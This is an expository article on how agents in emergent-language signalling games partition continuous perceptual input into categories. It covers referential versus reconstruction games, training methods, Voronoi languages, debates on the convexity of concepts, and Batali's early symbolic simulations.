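# How communicating agents divide continuous perception into categories

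## What the agents see, what they can say, and what counts as a category

An emergent language is a code that artificial agents develop by playing a cooperative game using signals with no preassigned meanings. Most of these games derive from the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. One agent, the sender, knows something that another, the receiver, needs to know, and can communicate it only through a signal. Researchers have run such games on computers for decades to study how languages might arise. The early agents were simple and largely hand-built, but since about 2016 many have been deep neural networks, some of which take photographs as input.

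Agents see photographs or colours, which vary continuously, but communicate with discrete signals. An agent with ten symbols has to use each one for many different sights, so it sorts what it sees into categories, which may not match any human word. The question is what determines the boundaries between these categories, and how a second agent comes to draw them in the same place.

### One round of the game

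Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built one of the first versions that used photographs. They took 463 everyday concepts (cat, apple, car and so on) and 100 pictures of each from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. A round goes like this:

- The program draws two concepts at random, picks one photograph of each, and marks one of the two as the target. The other is the distractor.
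- The sender sees both photographs, knows which is the target, and emits one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100.
- The receiver sees the same two photographs in random order, together with the symbol, and points to one of them.
- If it points to the target, both agents get a payoff of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

After 50,000 training games, the pairs found the target in 99 or 100% of test games in every configuration the experimenters tried. At the start, a symbol is only an index number. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that the agents get no supervision about how to use the symbols. They learn only from success or failure in the game.

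### Why a small vocabulary forces a partition

The collection holds 46,300 photographs. If a sender looks only at the target and has ten symbols, a perfectly even split assigns 4,630 photographs to each symbol. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) generalize this in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, where a sender is a function $S$ from inputs to messages. When there are fewer messages than inputs, $S$ has to be many-to-one, and all the inputs that share a message form a group. The groups do not overlap and together cover every input, so they partition the input space. If the input is truly continuous, any finite set of messages makes $S$ many-to-one.

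The argument applies less strictly to real experiments, partly because many allow longer messages. A vocabulary of $|V|$ symbols and messages of length $L$ allow $|V|^L$ different messages. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, used a $|V|$ of 10,000 and an $L$ of up to 14. That makes $10^{56}$ possible messages for about 74,000 training photographs, more than enough for a sender to give every picture its own name. Many senders also choose their symbols partly at random, which makes the boundaries between groups less sharp.

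In the game of Lazaridou and colleagues, the sender also sees the distractor, so it could adopt a code in which one symbol means "the brighter of the two" and another "the darker". The same photograph would then get different symbols in different rounds, and the code would distinguish the photographs in each pair without sorting photographs into kinds.

Nobody tells the agents where the boundaries should lie, and the payoff often leaves the matter open. Exchange symbols 3 and 7 in both agents and every score stays the same. The freedom extends to the groups themselves. Suppose the sender sees only the target, uses $K$ symbols equally often, and faces a receiver that has learned the code perfectly. A random distractor falls into a different group from the target with probability $1 - 1/K$, and then the receiver cannot miss. Otherwise it has to guess between two. Its success rate is therefore

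$$1 - \frac{1}{2K},$$

which gives 75% for two symbols, 95% for ten and 99.5% for a hundred. The shape of the groups does not appear in the formula. A partition into cats, cars and apples earns exactly as much as one drawn by lottery. Ben Zion and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. The catch is that a receiver has to learn the groups from examples, and a lottery is presumably much harder to learn, and to extend to new photographs, than a partition that follows some visible regularity.

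### Two games and two kinds of input

The game described so far is a referential game, in which the receiver must pick the target out of several candidates. Some papers call it a discrimination game, which is also the name of an older task for a single agent. Versions differ in how many distractors (the other candidates) there are and whether the sender sees them. Havrylov and Titov used 127 distractors and hid them from the sender. In *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, a survey of about ten years of this research, Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) report that the number has ranged from zero into the thousands. With zero distractors, the receiver sees one object and judges whether it is the one the sender meant.

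In a reconstruction game there are no candidates. The receiver gets the signal alone and has to produce a copy of the target. In the form that Ben Zion and colleagues analyse, the loss, meaning the quantity that training tries to make small, is the squared distance between the copy and the original:

$$\| R(S(x)) - x \|^2,$$

where $x$ is the target, $S(x)$ the signal and $R$ the receiver. In their referential game the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the receiver gave to the correct candidate. These losses reward different things. A reconstruction receiver that answers dark red when the target was crimson loses a little, and one that answers green loses a lot, so it matters how similar the members of a group are. A referential receiver needs only enough information to rule out the distractors it happens to face.

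The agents' input matters as much as their task. Perceptual input, such as the pixels of a picture, is continuous and unlabelled, and nothing in it marks off objects or properties. Symbolic input is a list in which each element already stands for one attribute or value, such as shape = circle. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) uses a signalling game with each kind of input. In the symbolic game, the agents observe vectors of zeros and ones that directly encode the information to communicate. In the perceptual game, a program draws an image, such as a red square, and the agents receive its pixels. Agents in the symbolic game don't have to discover that colour and shape are separate attributes, because the experimenter has already separated them.

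Bailey and colleagues list 34 main studies in their survey, which concentrates on languages that build complex messages out of simpler parts. More than half of the studies (18) used only symbolic input, which someone has already divided into categories. Eleven used only perceptual input, and five tried both.

Some experiments fall between these kinds of input. Lazaridou and colleagues used a previously trained vision network called VGG as the encoder, the part that turns an image into a list of numbers for the rest of the agent to use. They tried a list of 4,096 numbers from a layer near the top of VGG and a list of 1,000 numbers from its final layer. The 1,000 numbers are VGG's scores for 1,000 classes that people had defined, so an agent that receives them starts with input that already reflects a good deal of human sorting.

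### How networks learn through a discrete signal

A neural network normally learns by backpropagation. The program computes how a small change in each connection weight would change the loss, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This fails when the sender makes a discrete choice. If it always emits its highest-scoring symbol, a tiny change in its weights usually leaves the symbol unchanged and occasionally switches it to another, so the calculation gives no direction in which to adjust the weights. Experimenters have two common ways around this.

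**Reward.** REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, treats the sender as a gambler who learns from winnings. The network assigns a probability to each symbol and draws one accordingly. The receiver acts and a reward $R$ arrives. The update then moves the sender's weights in the direction

$$(R - B)\,\nabla \log \pi(m \mid x),$$

where $\pi(m \mid x)$ is the probability that the sender gave to the message $m$ it actually sent on seeing $x$, and $B$ is a baseline, often the average reward. If the round went better than average, that message becomes more likely for that input. If it went worse, less likely. The sender never learns which other symbol would have worked.

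On average these updates point in the right direction, but individual updates are very noisy. In *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) attribute the method's slow convergence to this noise. Some of it comes from lucky guesses. In a game with two candidates, an untrained receiver is right half the time by chance, and each correct guess strengthens whatever symbol the sender happened to emit.

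**A smooth stand-in for the choice.** Jang and colleagues replace the hard choice with a soft one during training. Let $\pi_i$ be the sender's probability for symbol $i$. The program adds a random number $g_i$ to each $\log \pi_i$, drawn from a distribution (the Gumbel distribution) chosen so that the largest total picks out symbol $i$ with probability exactly $\pi_i$. It then turns the totals into a blend of symbols:

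$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the blend is to a single symbol. For three symbols with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and without noise, the blend at $\tau = 10$ is nearly even, about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. At $\tau = 0.1$ it is about 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001, which is almost a single symbol. Because the blend changes smoothly with the weights, the receiver's error can propagate back through it to the sender.

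A blend of real numbers can carry far more information than one symbol, though, and agents exploit that. Havrylov and Titov saw success fall by up to 20% when agents trained on blends were tested with discrete symbols. The usual remedy is the "straight-through" version, in which the sender transmits a single symbol and the program uses the smooth blend only to compute the corrections. This makes them slightly wrong, but Havrylov and Titov found that after 400 updates the corrections almost always pointed within 90 degrees of the true direction.

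In their comparison, REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates as the straight-through method. It did better when messages were one symbol long, where the vocabulary constrains them most. They guess that in this easier setting, having updates that are right on average matters more than having steady ones.

The choice between the smooth method and learning by reward also affects what an experiment can model. The smooth method sends the receiver's exact error to the sender, "as if they were mentally connected" (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024, *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*). People have no such connection. That difference doesn't matter to engineers, but researchers modelling how separate creatures come to share categories have more reason to accept the slowness of learning by reward.

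### Symbol grounding and the sources of shared categories

The worry about where categories come from is older than these networks. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a system could mean anything to that system if it only manipulates them by their shape. He compared this to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more symbols and never to a thing in the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad aimed the argument only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that apply explicit rules to symbols.

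Harnad's proposed solution begins with two abilities, telling inputs apart and identifying them. Telling inputs apart includes judging how alike they are, and identifying them means giving the same name to a whole class of inputs. He argues that a faithful internal copy of the sensory input is enough for the first ability but not the second, because such copies blend continuously into one another and could be grouped in endlessly many ways. Identification needs a filter that keeps only the features that separate members of a category from the things people might confuse with them. He thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning such filters.

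A referential game with photographs trains something of this sort, but it only partly meets Harnad's standard for meaning. He calls names that are reliably tied to classes of input "just an inert taxonomy". For meaning, he also requires that names be combined into descriptions. For example, someone who knows horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra can recognise one from the words "horse with stripes".

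Harnad's filter gives one agent its categories. Communication needs two agents whose categories are close enough. Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, sort the proposed explanations into three:

- **Nativism.** Everyone is born with the same categories, and a child has only to learn their names. To build this into artificial agents, an experimenter would let a genome fix the categories and evolve it, with success in communication as the selection pressure.
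- **Empiricism.** Everyone has similar senses, similar ways of learning and a similar environment, so everyone finds the same clusters in the data. Here too language only adds labels.
- **Culturalism.** Bodies and environments leave too much open, and people need feedback from one another to settle on the same categories. Language then helps to shape the categories that it names.

The last position faces what Steels and Belpaeme call a chicken-and-egg problem. It seems that people must already share a colour category to name it, which makes it unclear how naming could help create it. Steels answers in *The role of language in learning grounded representations* that language gives agents feedback that narrows down the representations they might otherwise form. Steels and Belpaeme think that all three sources play a part, at least in artificial agents, and take no side on humans. They chose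 colour as their test case, and one published reply, *Language and the game of life*, objects that colour categories are unrepresentative of categories in general and that language involves more than naming.

The three sources can be hard to separate in a neural agent. Its architecture and any pretrained encoder act as an endowment, the photographs it sees have their own clusters, and the payoff supplies feedback. If two agents with the same frozen encoder settle on a tidy partition, the game may have contributed little to it.

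### Success, agreement and human kinds

Whether the agents succeed, whether they agree on a partition, and whether that partition matches human categories are three separate questions. A high score therefore does not prove that the agents have found categories like ours.

Success is easy to measure as the share of rounds won, but agreement needs a separate measure when agents swap roles or there are more than two of them. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a game in which one agent holds a fruit, the other holds two tools, and they must work out which tool suits the fruit. The agents did well, yet the same agent used different codes for the same meanings depending on its role. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) therefore measures both a population's average success and its coherence, the probability that two agents use the same symbol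 for the same scene. Either can be high without the other. If every agent always emits symbol 1, coherence is perfect but the receivers can only guess. If all agents group the world identically but each uses private names that the others have learned, success is high and coherence is low. High coherence therefore requires agents to share names as well as a partition.

Lazaridou and colleagues measured how well the symbols matched human categories with a score called purity. They grouped objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each, then calculated the share of objects that belonged to their group's most common category, using 20 broad human categories such as mammal and weapon. The best sender used 58 symbols and reached 46%, against 19% for a random assignment. A sender of another design used only two symbols and won 99% of its games, but its purity was about 20%. A later replication,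 which Lazaridou and Baroni report, gives stronger evidence against treating these symbols as words. Agents trained on photographs went on to play nearly as well with blobs of random noise, which depict no objects.

Purity has its own weakness, because the score depends on which human categories the experimenter picks. A two-symbol code sorts objects into two groups, and only the most common category in each group counts as correct. Nearly all other objects therefore count as errors, even if the code divides them sensibly. The two-symbol senders seemed to Lazaridou and colleagues to be dividing objects, noisily, into living and non-living, a distinction people also make. Human categories come at several levels, so the same photograph can be correctly labelled "animal", "dog" or "Chihuahua".

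## Which divisions of a continuous space the theory predicts

With one random distractor, a referential game rewards a random partition as highly as one into cats, cars and apples. A game whose loss grows with the distance between the receiver's answer and the target constrains the partition much more. Many of the partition's properties can then be derived from the payoff alone, without training a network.

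### A game in which near misses count

Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009), in *Voronoi Languages*, study a sender that observes a point $t$ in a continuous space and has only $N$ words. The space can be a line, a square or have many more dimensions, and every part of it has some chance of containing $t$. The receiver answers each word $k$ with a fixed point $i_k$. Both agents incur the same loss, which grows with the straight-line distance between $t$ and $i_k$. In the paper's main examples, the loss is the squared distance, which makes this a reconstruction game.

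Suppose first that the receiver's answers are fixed. The sender can do no better than choose the word whose answer lies nearest to $t$. If the choice is between two words with answers $a$ and $b$, it should use the first when

$$\|t-a\|^2 < \|t-b\|^2.$$

Multiplying this out puts $\|t\|^2$ on both sides, where it cancels, and leaves

$$2\,t\cdot(b-a) < \|b\|^2 - \|a\|^2.$$

The remaining terms are linear in $t$, so the boundary is flat. It is a straight line if the space is a square and a plane if the space is a solid, and it runs midway between $a$ and $b$. The points on one side of a flat boundary form a convex set, since a straight path between any two of them never crosses it. With more than two words, the cell for word $k$ contains the points on $k$'s side of every such boundary, so it is also convex, because the overlap of convex sets is convex. This kind of division, in which each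 point belongs to the nearest of several centres, is called a Voronoi tessellation.

Even if the receiver answers with badly placed points, the sender's best reply is still to divide the space into convex cells around those points.

Now fix the cells and let the receiver choose. On getting word $k$, it knows only that $t$ lies somewhere in the cell $C_k$. If it answers $r$, its expected squared loss is

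$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|t-r\|^2 \mid t \in C_k\big] = \mathrm{Var}[t \mid t \in C_k] + \|r-\mu_k\|^2,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average of the points in the cell. The receiver has no control over the variance, so it should answer $\mu_k$. (If the loss is plain distance, the best estimate is a kind of median instead.) Jäger and colleagues treat this answer as the word's prototype, like the typical shade of blue.

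A Voronoi language is a pair of strategies in which each point gets the word with the nearest prototype and each prototype is the best estimate for its cell. Jäger and colleagues prove that any language with the lowest possible loss is a Voronoi language that uses every word. They also prove that the Voronoi languages that use every word are exactly the game's strict Nash equilibria, the pairs of strategies in which either agent would do worse by changing strategy alone.

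### Two words on a line and on a square

Take the interval from 0 to 1, with all points equally likely and two words. Let $K$ be the boundary. The best estimates are the midpoints of the two cells, $K/2$ and $(1+K)/2$, and the boundary has to lie halfway between them:

$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{K}{2} + \tfrac{1+K}{2}\right) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac{K}{2}.$$

The only solution is $K = 1/2$, with prototypes at $1/4$ and $3/4$. The loss is $1/48$, a quarter of the $1/12$ loss for a receiver that gets no signal and always answers $1/2$.

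The same equation shows how two agents could reach the boundary at 0.5 by adjusting to each other. If the boundary starts at 0.3, the receiver's best answers are 0.15 and 0.65. Their midpoint is 0.4, so the sender moves the boundary there, and the next exchange moves it to 0.45. Each exchange halves the boundary's distance from 0.5.

A square with sides of length 1 has more than one solution. A boundary through the middle, parallel to a side, gives two rectangles and a loss of $5/48$, about 0.104. A diagonal boundary gives two triangles and a loss of $1/9$, about 0.111. Both divisions are Voronoi languages. Boundaries at angles in between don't give Voronoi languages, because the averages of their cells would generate a different boundary.

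In the diagonal language, neither agent can gain by changing alone, but the two can gain by changing together. Turn the boundary so that it runs from height $a$ on the left edge to height $1-a$ on the right, and let the receiver adopt the new averages. The calculations of Jäger and colleagues imply a loss of

$$\tfrac19 - \tfrac19\,a^2(1-a)^2,$$

which falls steadily from $1/9$ on the diagonal to $5/48$ when the boundary is level. They therefore find the diagonal language unstable under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies that do better than average become more common. A small group that shares the same slight tilt can spread through the population.

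### Stable languages that are not the best

Evolution doesn't always find the best language, though. Jäger and colleagues show this with a rectangle whose sides differ slightly in length. Cutting across the long side gives two compact cells and a lower loss than cutting across the short side, which gives two long, thin ones. If the long side is less than about 1.22 times the short one, the worse split is also stable, because every small change to it raises the loss. On a rectangle measuring 1.1 by 1, its loss is about 12% higher than that of the better split. Which split a population reaches depends on where it started, so two populations with identical senses, inputs and payoffs can settle on different categories.

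A population can stay slightly away from the best language because its members agree with each other. If all agents on the interval have their boundary and prototypes 0.1 too far to the right, their loss when talking to each other is about 0.026. When one of them talks to an agent with the optimal language, the average loss over both directions is about 0.028. A few newcomers with the optimal language would therefore do worse than everybody else.

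With more words, exact solutions become hard to find, so Jäger and colleagues use simulation. Their program draws random points, assigns each to the nearest prototype, moves every prototype to the average of its points and repeats. With three words on a square, one run quickly left its starting language, stayed for a while in another unstable one, and by step 1,000 had reached a third that lasted. With many words, the cells become roughly hexagonal instead of forming a square grid. If $n$ cells cover a large area and edge effects don't matter, the loss is about $0.192/n$ for triangles, $0.167/n$ for squares and $0.160/n$ for hexagons. Hexagons reduce the loss by only about 4% compared with squares, so another fairly small pressure could presumably override this advantage.

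### What uneven inputs do to the boundaries

So far all points have been equally likely. When some are more common than others, Voronoi languages have smaller cells where points are common and larger cells where they are rare. For example, suppose inputs on the interval become steadily more common towards 1 (a density of $2x$). The two conditions then give $K^2 + K - 1 = 0$, so the boundary moves from 0.5 to about 0.618. The upper cell covers 38% of the line but receives 62% of the inputs, so the agents use its word more often. Grouping these inputs under one word causes little error because they lie close together.

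Uneven frequencies can also reduce the number of stable languages. In a circular space where all points are equally likely, rotating any stable language gives another. In *Convex Meanings and Evolutionary Stability*, Jäger puts four common points near the edge of a circular space and names them red, yellow, green and blue, in that order. All other points are so rare that they hardly matter. Blue and green are the closest pair, followed by red and yellow, and red is slightly more frequent than the other three. With two words, the only stable partition groups red with yellow and green with blue.

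With three words, two partitions are stable. One separates red from yellow and groups green with blue, and the other separates green from blue and groups red with yellow. Jäger added occasional random changes of strategy and ran the simulation for 20,000 steps. The population spent 18,847 steps with the first partition and 1,054 with the second, and never switched from the first to the second. He largely stipulated the positions and frequencies, so the simulation shows that small asymmetries can favor one stable partition over another, but not that they explain any human vocabulary.

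### What a referential game leaves open

The simulation method is close to a standard tool of data analysis called k-means clustering, which sorts data into $k$ groups by alternating the same two steps. Ben Zion and colleagues make the connection precise for emergent language. If the receiver in a reconstruction game can learn any function from signals to answers, the best sender is the one that minimizes

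$$\sum_m P(m)\,\mathrm{Var}[X \mid m],$$

where $X$ is the input and $P(m)$ is how often the sender uses signal $m$. This is the quantity that k-means tries to minimize, with one cluster per signal. The reason is the one given above: the receiver answers with the average of each group, and what is left is the spread around that average.

They compare this with semantic consistency, which requires two inputs that share a signal to be closer together, on average, than two random inputs. Formally, the sum above must be smaller than $\mathrm{Var}[X]$, the variance of all the inputs. Every optimal sender in a reconstruction game meets this condition if at least one available sender does.

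A referential game has a different optimum. Suppose that the experimenter draws the distractors independently of the target and that the receiver has learned the code perfectly. It can rule out every candidate that would have received a different signal, and can only spread its bets evenly over the rest. If $c$ candidates remain, its loss is $\log c$. One of them is the target, and each of the $d-1$ distractors is another with probability $P(m)$. The expected loss is therefore

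$$\sum_m P(m)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 + \mathrm{Binomial}(d-1,\,P(m))\big)\big],$$

where the binomial term is the random number of distractors that share the target's signal. The only thing about the partition that enters this formula is how often the sender uses each signal. Using them all equally often is optimal, whatever the groups contain.

Four equally likely objects make the difference concrete. Put them at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line and allow two signals. There are three ways to form two pairs:

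| Groups | Mean squared error in a reconstruction game | Success in a referential game with one distractor | Semantically consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with 1, and 10 with 11 | 0.25 | 75% | Yes |
| 0 with 10, and 1 with 11 | 25 | 75% | Yes, narrowly |
| 0 with 11, and 1 with 10 | 25.25 | 75% | No |

In the second row, for example, the receiver answers 5 or 6 and is always off by 5. The referential game gives 75% in every row, as it does for any two signals used equally often when the draw may repeat the target.

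The second row also shows that semantic consistency is easy to satisfy. The total variance is 25.25, so a partition that groups 0 with 10 is consistent even though it only lowers the variance to 25. A partition fails only if all its groups have the same average. The definition is useful for proving that optimal referential play does not guarantee even this weak property, but how far the variance falls matters more when judging an actual code.

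### Adding labels to the game

Experimenters often choose distractors less blindly, and Ben Zion and colleagues work out what several variants reward. In one, every input has a label, such as the digit it depicts, and the distractors always have a different label from the target. With one distractor, the best sender minimizes

$$\sum_m P(m)^2 - \sum_m\sum_y P(m,y)^2,$$

where $P(m,y)$ is how often signal $m$ and label $y$ occur together. The first term favours using the signals evenly, and the second favours giving each signal to inputs with a single label. Call 0 and 1 "small" and 10 and 11 "large" in the example above, and grouping neighbours now wins every round, while grouping 0 with 10 still wins 75%.

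If the distractor always has the same label as the target, the preference reverses. Grouping neighbours doesn't help the receiver, so it succeeds 50% of the time, while the odd-looking partition still gives a 75% success rate. A third variant replaces the target among the candidates with another input that has the same label, which the receiver has to find. The best signals are then as informative as possible about the labels and need not carry any other information.

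Referential games can produce human categories when the experimenter uses human labels to select the distractors. If the agents in such a game develop one signal per digit, they have recovered the division used to select the candidates. This result is little evidence about whether they would have found digits on their own.

In a fourth variant, the receiver spreads its probability over the entire data set instead of a few candidates. Many papers call this a reconstruction game too. Ben Zion and colleagues show that it rewards signals that carry as much information about the input as possible, but the reward still doesn't depend on distance, so near misses get no reward and the groups need not be compact.

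### What trained agents did

Ben Zion and colleagues tested the theory on two sets of images. Each picture in Shapes shows one object with a random shape, colour and position, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. The agents sent messages of four symbols drawn from a set of 10, which allows 10,000 different messages. The referential agents trained with 40 distractors. To test the reconstruction agents on the referential task, the experimenters counted the candidate closest to the receiver's reconstruction as the receiver's choice.

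They measured the variance within each group of images that shared a signal. Small groups tend to have low variance, so they compared each code with a random one that kept the group sizes and shuffled the images. The last column gives the reduction in variance against that baseline, calculated from their averages.

| Images and game | Different signals used | Success among 41 candidates | Variance within groups | Same, after shuffling | Reduction |
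|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 307 | 32% | 1,334 | 2,555 | 48% |
| Shapes, referential | 252 | 62% | 2,280 | 2,794 | 18% |
| MNIST, reconstruction | 2,524 | 88% | 372 | 1,030 | 64% |
| MNIST, referential | 402 | 79% | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31% |
| MNIST, referential, distractors with other labels | 287 | 87% | 1,382 | 1,822 | 24% |

Reconstruction gives much more compact groups on both sets, which supports the main prediction. On Shapes, the referential agents were nearly twice as successful at picking out the target, but their groups were far less compact, so higher success does not imply more compact groups.

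Two results fit the theory less well. The referential payoff does not depend on which images are grouped together, yet the images within groups were clearly more alike than chance would produce. The most likely reason is the network itself, which tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. The theory also predicts that referential agents will spread their messages over as many signals as possible, but on MNIST they used 402 out of 10,000, while the reconstruction agents used 2,524. Ben Zion and colleagues do not explain this gap, but they note that their proofs concern optimal solutions, which training may not reach.

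These proofs assume a receiver that can learn every code, which no real receiver can do, so Ben Zion and colleagues also analyse a restricted one. Its answers can change only gradually as the signal changes, and its largest error must be fairly small. With the best sender for this receiver in a reconstruction game, inputs are similar if they share a signal or have neighbouring signals, such as messages that differ in one symbol. In a referential game, the same restrictions still don't guarantee that inputs with the same signal are similar.

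The loss from the worst error may be at most a quarter of the average loss from always giving the single best answer. This condition is quite demanding. On the unit interval, the optimal two-word language fails it, and a language needs at least four words to meet it. The direct experimental test of neighbouring signals was indecisive.

The other assumption is that distance between inputs represents difference in meaning. For raw pixels this is often wrong. Moving a red square across the picture changes most of the relevant pixels, although it is still a red square. In the MNIST results, a better match to the digits did not always come with a larger reduction in pixel variance. Of the three games, the one with labelled distractors improved most over chance in matching signals to digits but reduced pixel variance the least. Reconstruction did well on both, with a nearly perfect match to the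 digits, presumably because images of the same digit usually overlap. The digits are centred and black-and-white, and one can't count on the same overlap in photographs of dogs. Ben Zion and colleagues suggest measuring distance between the outputs of a pretrained encoder instead, which may be more sensible but brings in whatever categories the encoder has already learned.

### Similar in the world or similar in payoff

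The philosopher Cailin O'Connor raises the same issue about living things in *Evolving Perceptual Categories* (2014). The paper analyses sim-max games, in which the payoff falls as the receiver's act gets further from the ideal one. The games of Jäger and colleagues are of this kind. O'Connor uses sim-max games to model signalling within a single organism, where the state of the world causes a perceptual signal and the signal leads to behaviour.

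O'Connor argues that similarity enters the game only through the payoffs, so convex cells don't imply that evolved categories group things that are alike in the world. One can write down the whole game as a list of states, a list of acts and a payoff for each state-act pair, without mentioning geometry. Two very different states belong at the same point of the space if each act has the same payoff in both.

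A vervet monkey should respond in the same way to a leopard 20 feet away and a leopard 21 feet away, because the physical situations are alike and the same act suits both. But if one escape pattern also works against human hunters, the monkey doesn't need separate categories for leopards and hunters. Similarly, surfaces that reflect light in nearly identical ways look alike to humans, but so do some surfaces that reflect it quite differently. O'Connor concludes that categories often group similar things together but are less reliable at separating different ones.

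O'Connor's position falls between two views. On one, the function of perception is to recover the structure of the world. The psychologist Donald Hoffman rejects this because evolution rewards fitness, not accuracy. O'Connor accepts that payoffs determine the categories, but replies that Hoffman's conclusion follows only if payoffs are largely unrelated to the structure of the world. The leopard case suggests that they are often closely related to it. The same argument applies to artificial agents, where choosing a squared pixel loss determines which pictures count as similar.

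In the later paper *Games and Kinds*, O'Connor (2016) uses the argument against the view that words pick out natural clusters of properties. Even a vocabulary that follows the clusters can be partly conventional, as the two stable splits of a rectangle illustrate. Where success depends on something other than the clusters, there is no reason to expect words to follow them.

Convexity also has an exception. O'Connor reports Elliott Wagner's result that some partitions without Voronoi cells can persist when each agent plays both roles. These partitions become less likely as the number of states grows, so the exception may not matter much for nearly continuous input.

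### Whether natural categories are convex

These models bear on an older claim by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors that natural properties, such as the meanings of simple adjectives, are convex regions of a conceptual space. Each dimension of the space is a way things can differ, each object is a point, and distance measures dissimilarity. Convexity implies that if two shades are both red, every shade between them should be red as well. Jäger (2007), in *The evolution of convex categories*, argues that convexity doesn't have to be a basic assumption, because it follows from the way communication strategies evolve.

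In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández-Conde objects that the argument is circular, because Jäger assumes ordinary straight-line distance, which forces cells around prototypes to be convex. The derivation above shows this, since it worked only because $\|t\|^2$ cancelled. Convexity can fail with city-block distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical differences. With prototypes at $(0,0)$ and $(2,1)$, the points $(1.4,\,0)$ and $(0.4,\,2)$ are both closer to the first prototype, but the point halfway between them, $(0.9,\,1)$, is closer to the second, so the first category isn't convex.

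Hernández-Conde gives some reason to take this seriously for people. In one experiment from 1972, the distance formula that best fitted human judgements had an exponent of 1.7, where 1 means city blocks and 2 means straight lines. He also suggests that people may weight categories by experience. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs and three foxes might call an ambiguous animal a dog even if it is slightly closer to the typical fox. With unequal weights, the squared terms no longer cancel and the boundary becomes a circle around the fox category. The dog category surrounds that circle, so it has a hole in it and is not convex. Prototypes on their own require only that each category be star-shaped, meaning that it contains every point between any of its members and the prototype.

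In *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors replies that he never claimed convexity must hold. He says it is a prediction, and that it would have no empirical content if nothing could violate it. He also denies that all categories come from Voronoi cells. "Long" and "heavy" have no prototype, he says, yet each covers a convex stretch of its scale.

This is a fair answer, but it means the mathematics can't serve as the evidence. Testing the prediction requires measuring the space without using the categories, for instance from people's judgements of similarity, and then checking the shape of the categories in it. The same caution applies to artificial agents. An optimal sender in a reconstruction game with squared pixel loss has convex cells in pixel space by construction, but those cells may be quite ragged in a space of human similarity judgements.

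Most of the support concerns properties such as colour. Strößner, in *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces*, accepts Jäger's argument for these properties but points out that it doesn't extend easily to nouns. "Apple" covers colour, shape, taste and more, and these vary together, so a green apple is more likely to be sour. To capture such correlations, Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, give up convexity and represent concepts as star-shaped sets with blurred edges.

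## Games in which the world arrives already split into symbols

The theory so far has assumed that agents have to divide a continuous space. In many experiments on emergent language, the agents instead receive symbolic input, so someone has done much of the dividing before the game begins.

### What the experimenter has already decided

Take a world with three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle). A common way to write "red circle" gives each value its own slot, with 1 for present and 0 for absent:

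$$(\underbrace{1,0,0}_{\text{colour}},\ \underbrace{1,0,0}_{\text{shape}}).$$

As perceptual input, the same object might be a 124-by-124-pixel image. Each pixel has a brightness for red, green and blue, so the agent receives 46,128 numbers, none of which stands for "red" or "circle".

Suppose the circle is 40 pixels across. Replacing it with a red square of the same width changes about 340 pixels, while moving it sideways by its own width changes about 2,500. Measured in pixels, the red circle is much closer to a red square in the same place than to the same circle after the move. In the vector, moving the circle changes nothing, and replacing it with the square changes two numbers.

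Someone had to choose which features of an object the vector would describe, and they included colour and shape but left out position and size. They also had to divide colour into discrete values, which set where red ends, and separate the object from its background, which the vector doesn't represent.

The format also fixes how similar things are. If this world had orange as a fourth colour, red would be exactly as far from orange as from blue, because any two colours differ in two slots. No colour lies between two others, so every group of colours is trivially convex, and the results about boundaries and prototypes do not apply. The agents still have to decide which signal goes with which value, whether to combine signals, and which objects share a signal when there are fewer signals than objects.

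### From Batali's simulations to the present

The practice of giving agents a world already split into symbols is older than deep learning. In simulations that John Batali published in 1998, twenty small neural networks learned to communicate about 100 meanings, each a list of ten zeros and ones. *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning From Raw Visual Input* (Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas, 2018) describes the set-up. The first four digits gave the subject and stood for speaker, hearer, other and plural, so 1000 was "me" and 1001 was "we". The last six gave one of ten predicates, such as "tired" or "angry", each with its own arbitrary pattern of three ones.

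In each round, one agent learned from ten teachers. A teacher built its message from the letters a, b, c and d, always adding the letter that brought its own interpretation of the message closest to the intended meaning. The learner then adjusted its weights so that its internal state after reading the message matched the ten digits. After training, part of the language looked like this:

| | tired | scared | sick |
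|---|---|---|---|
| me | cd | ca | da |
| you | cdc | cac | dac |
| one | cda | caa | daa |
| they | cdab | caab | daab |

The beginning of a message gave the predicate and the ending gave the subject, though some predicates, such as "silly", were expressed less regularly. When Batali left ten of the 100 meanings out of training, the agents could still communicate about those ten.

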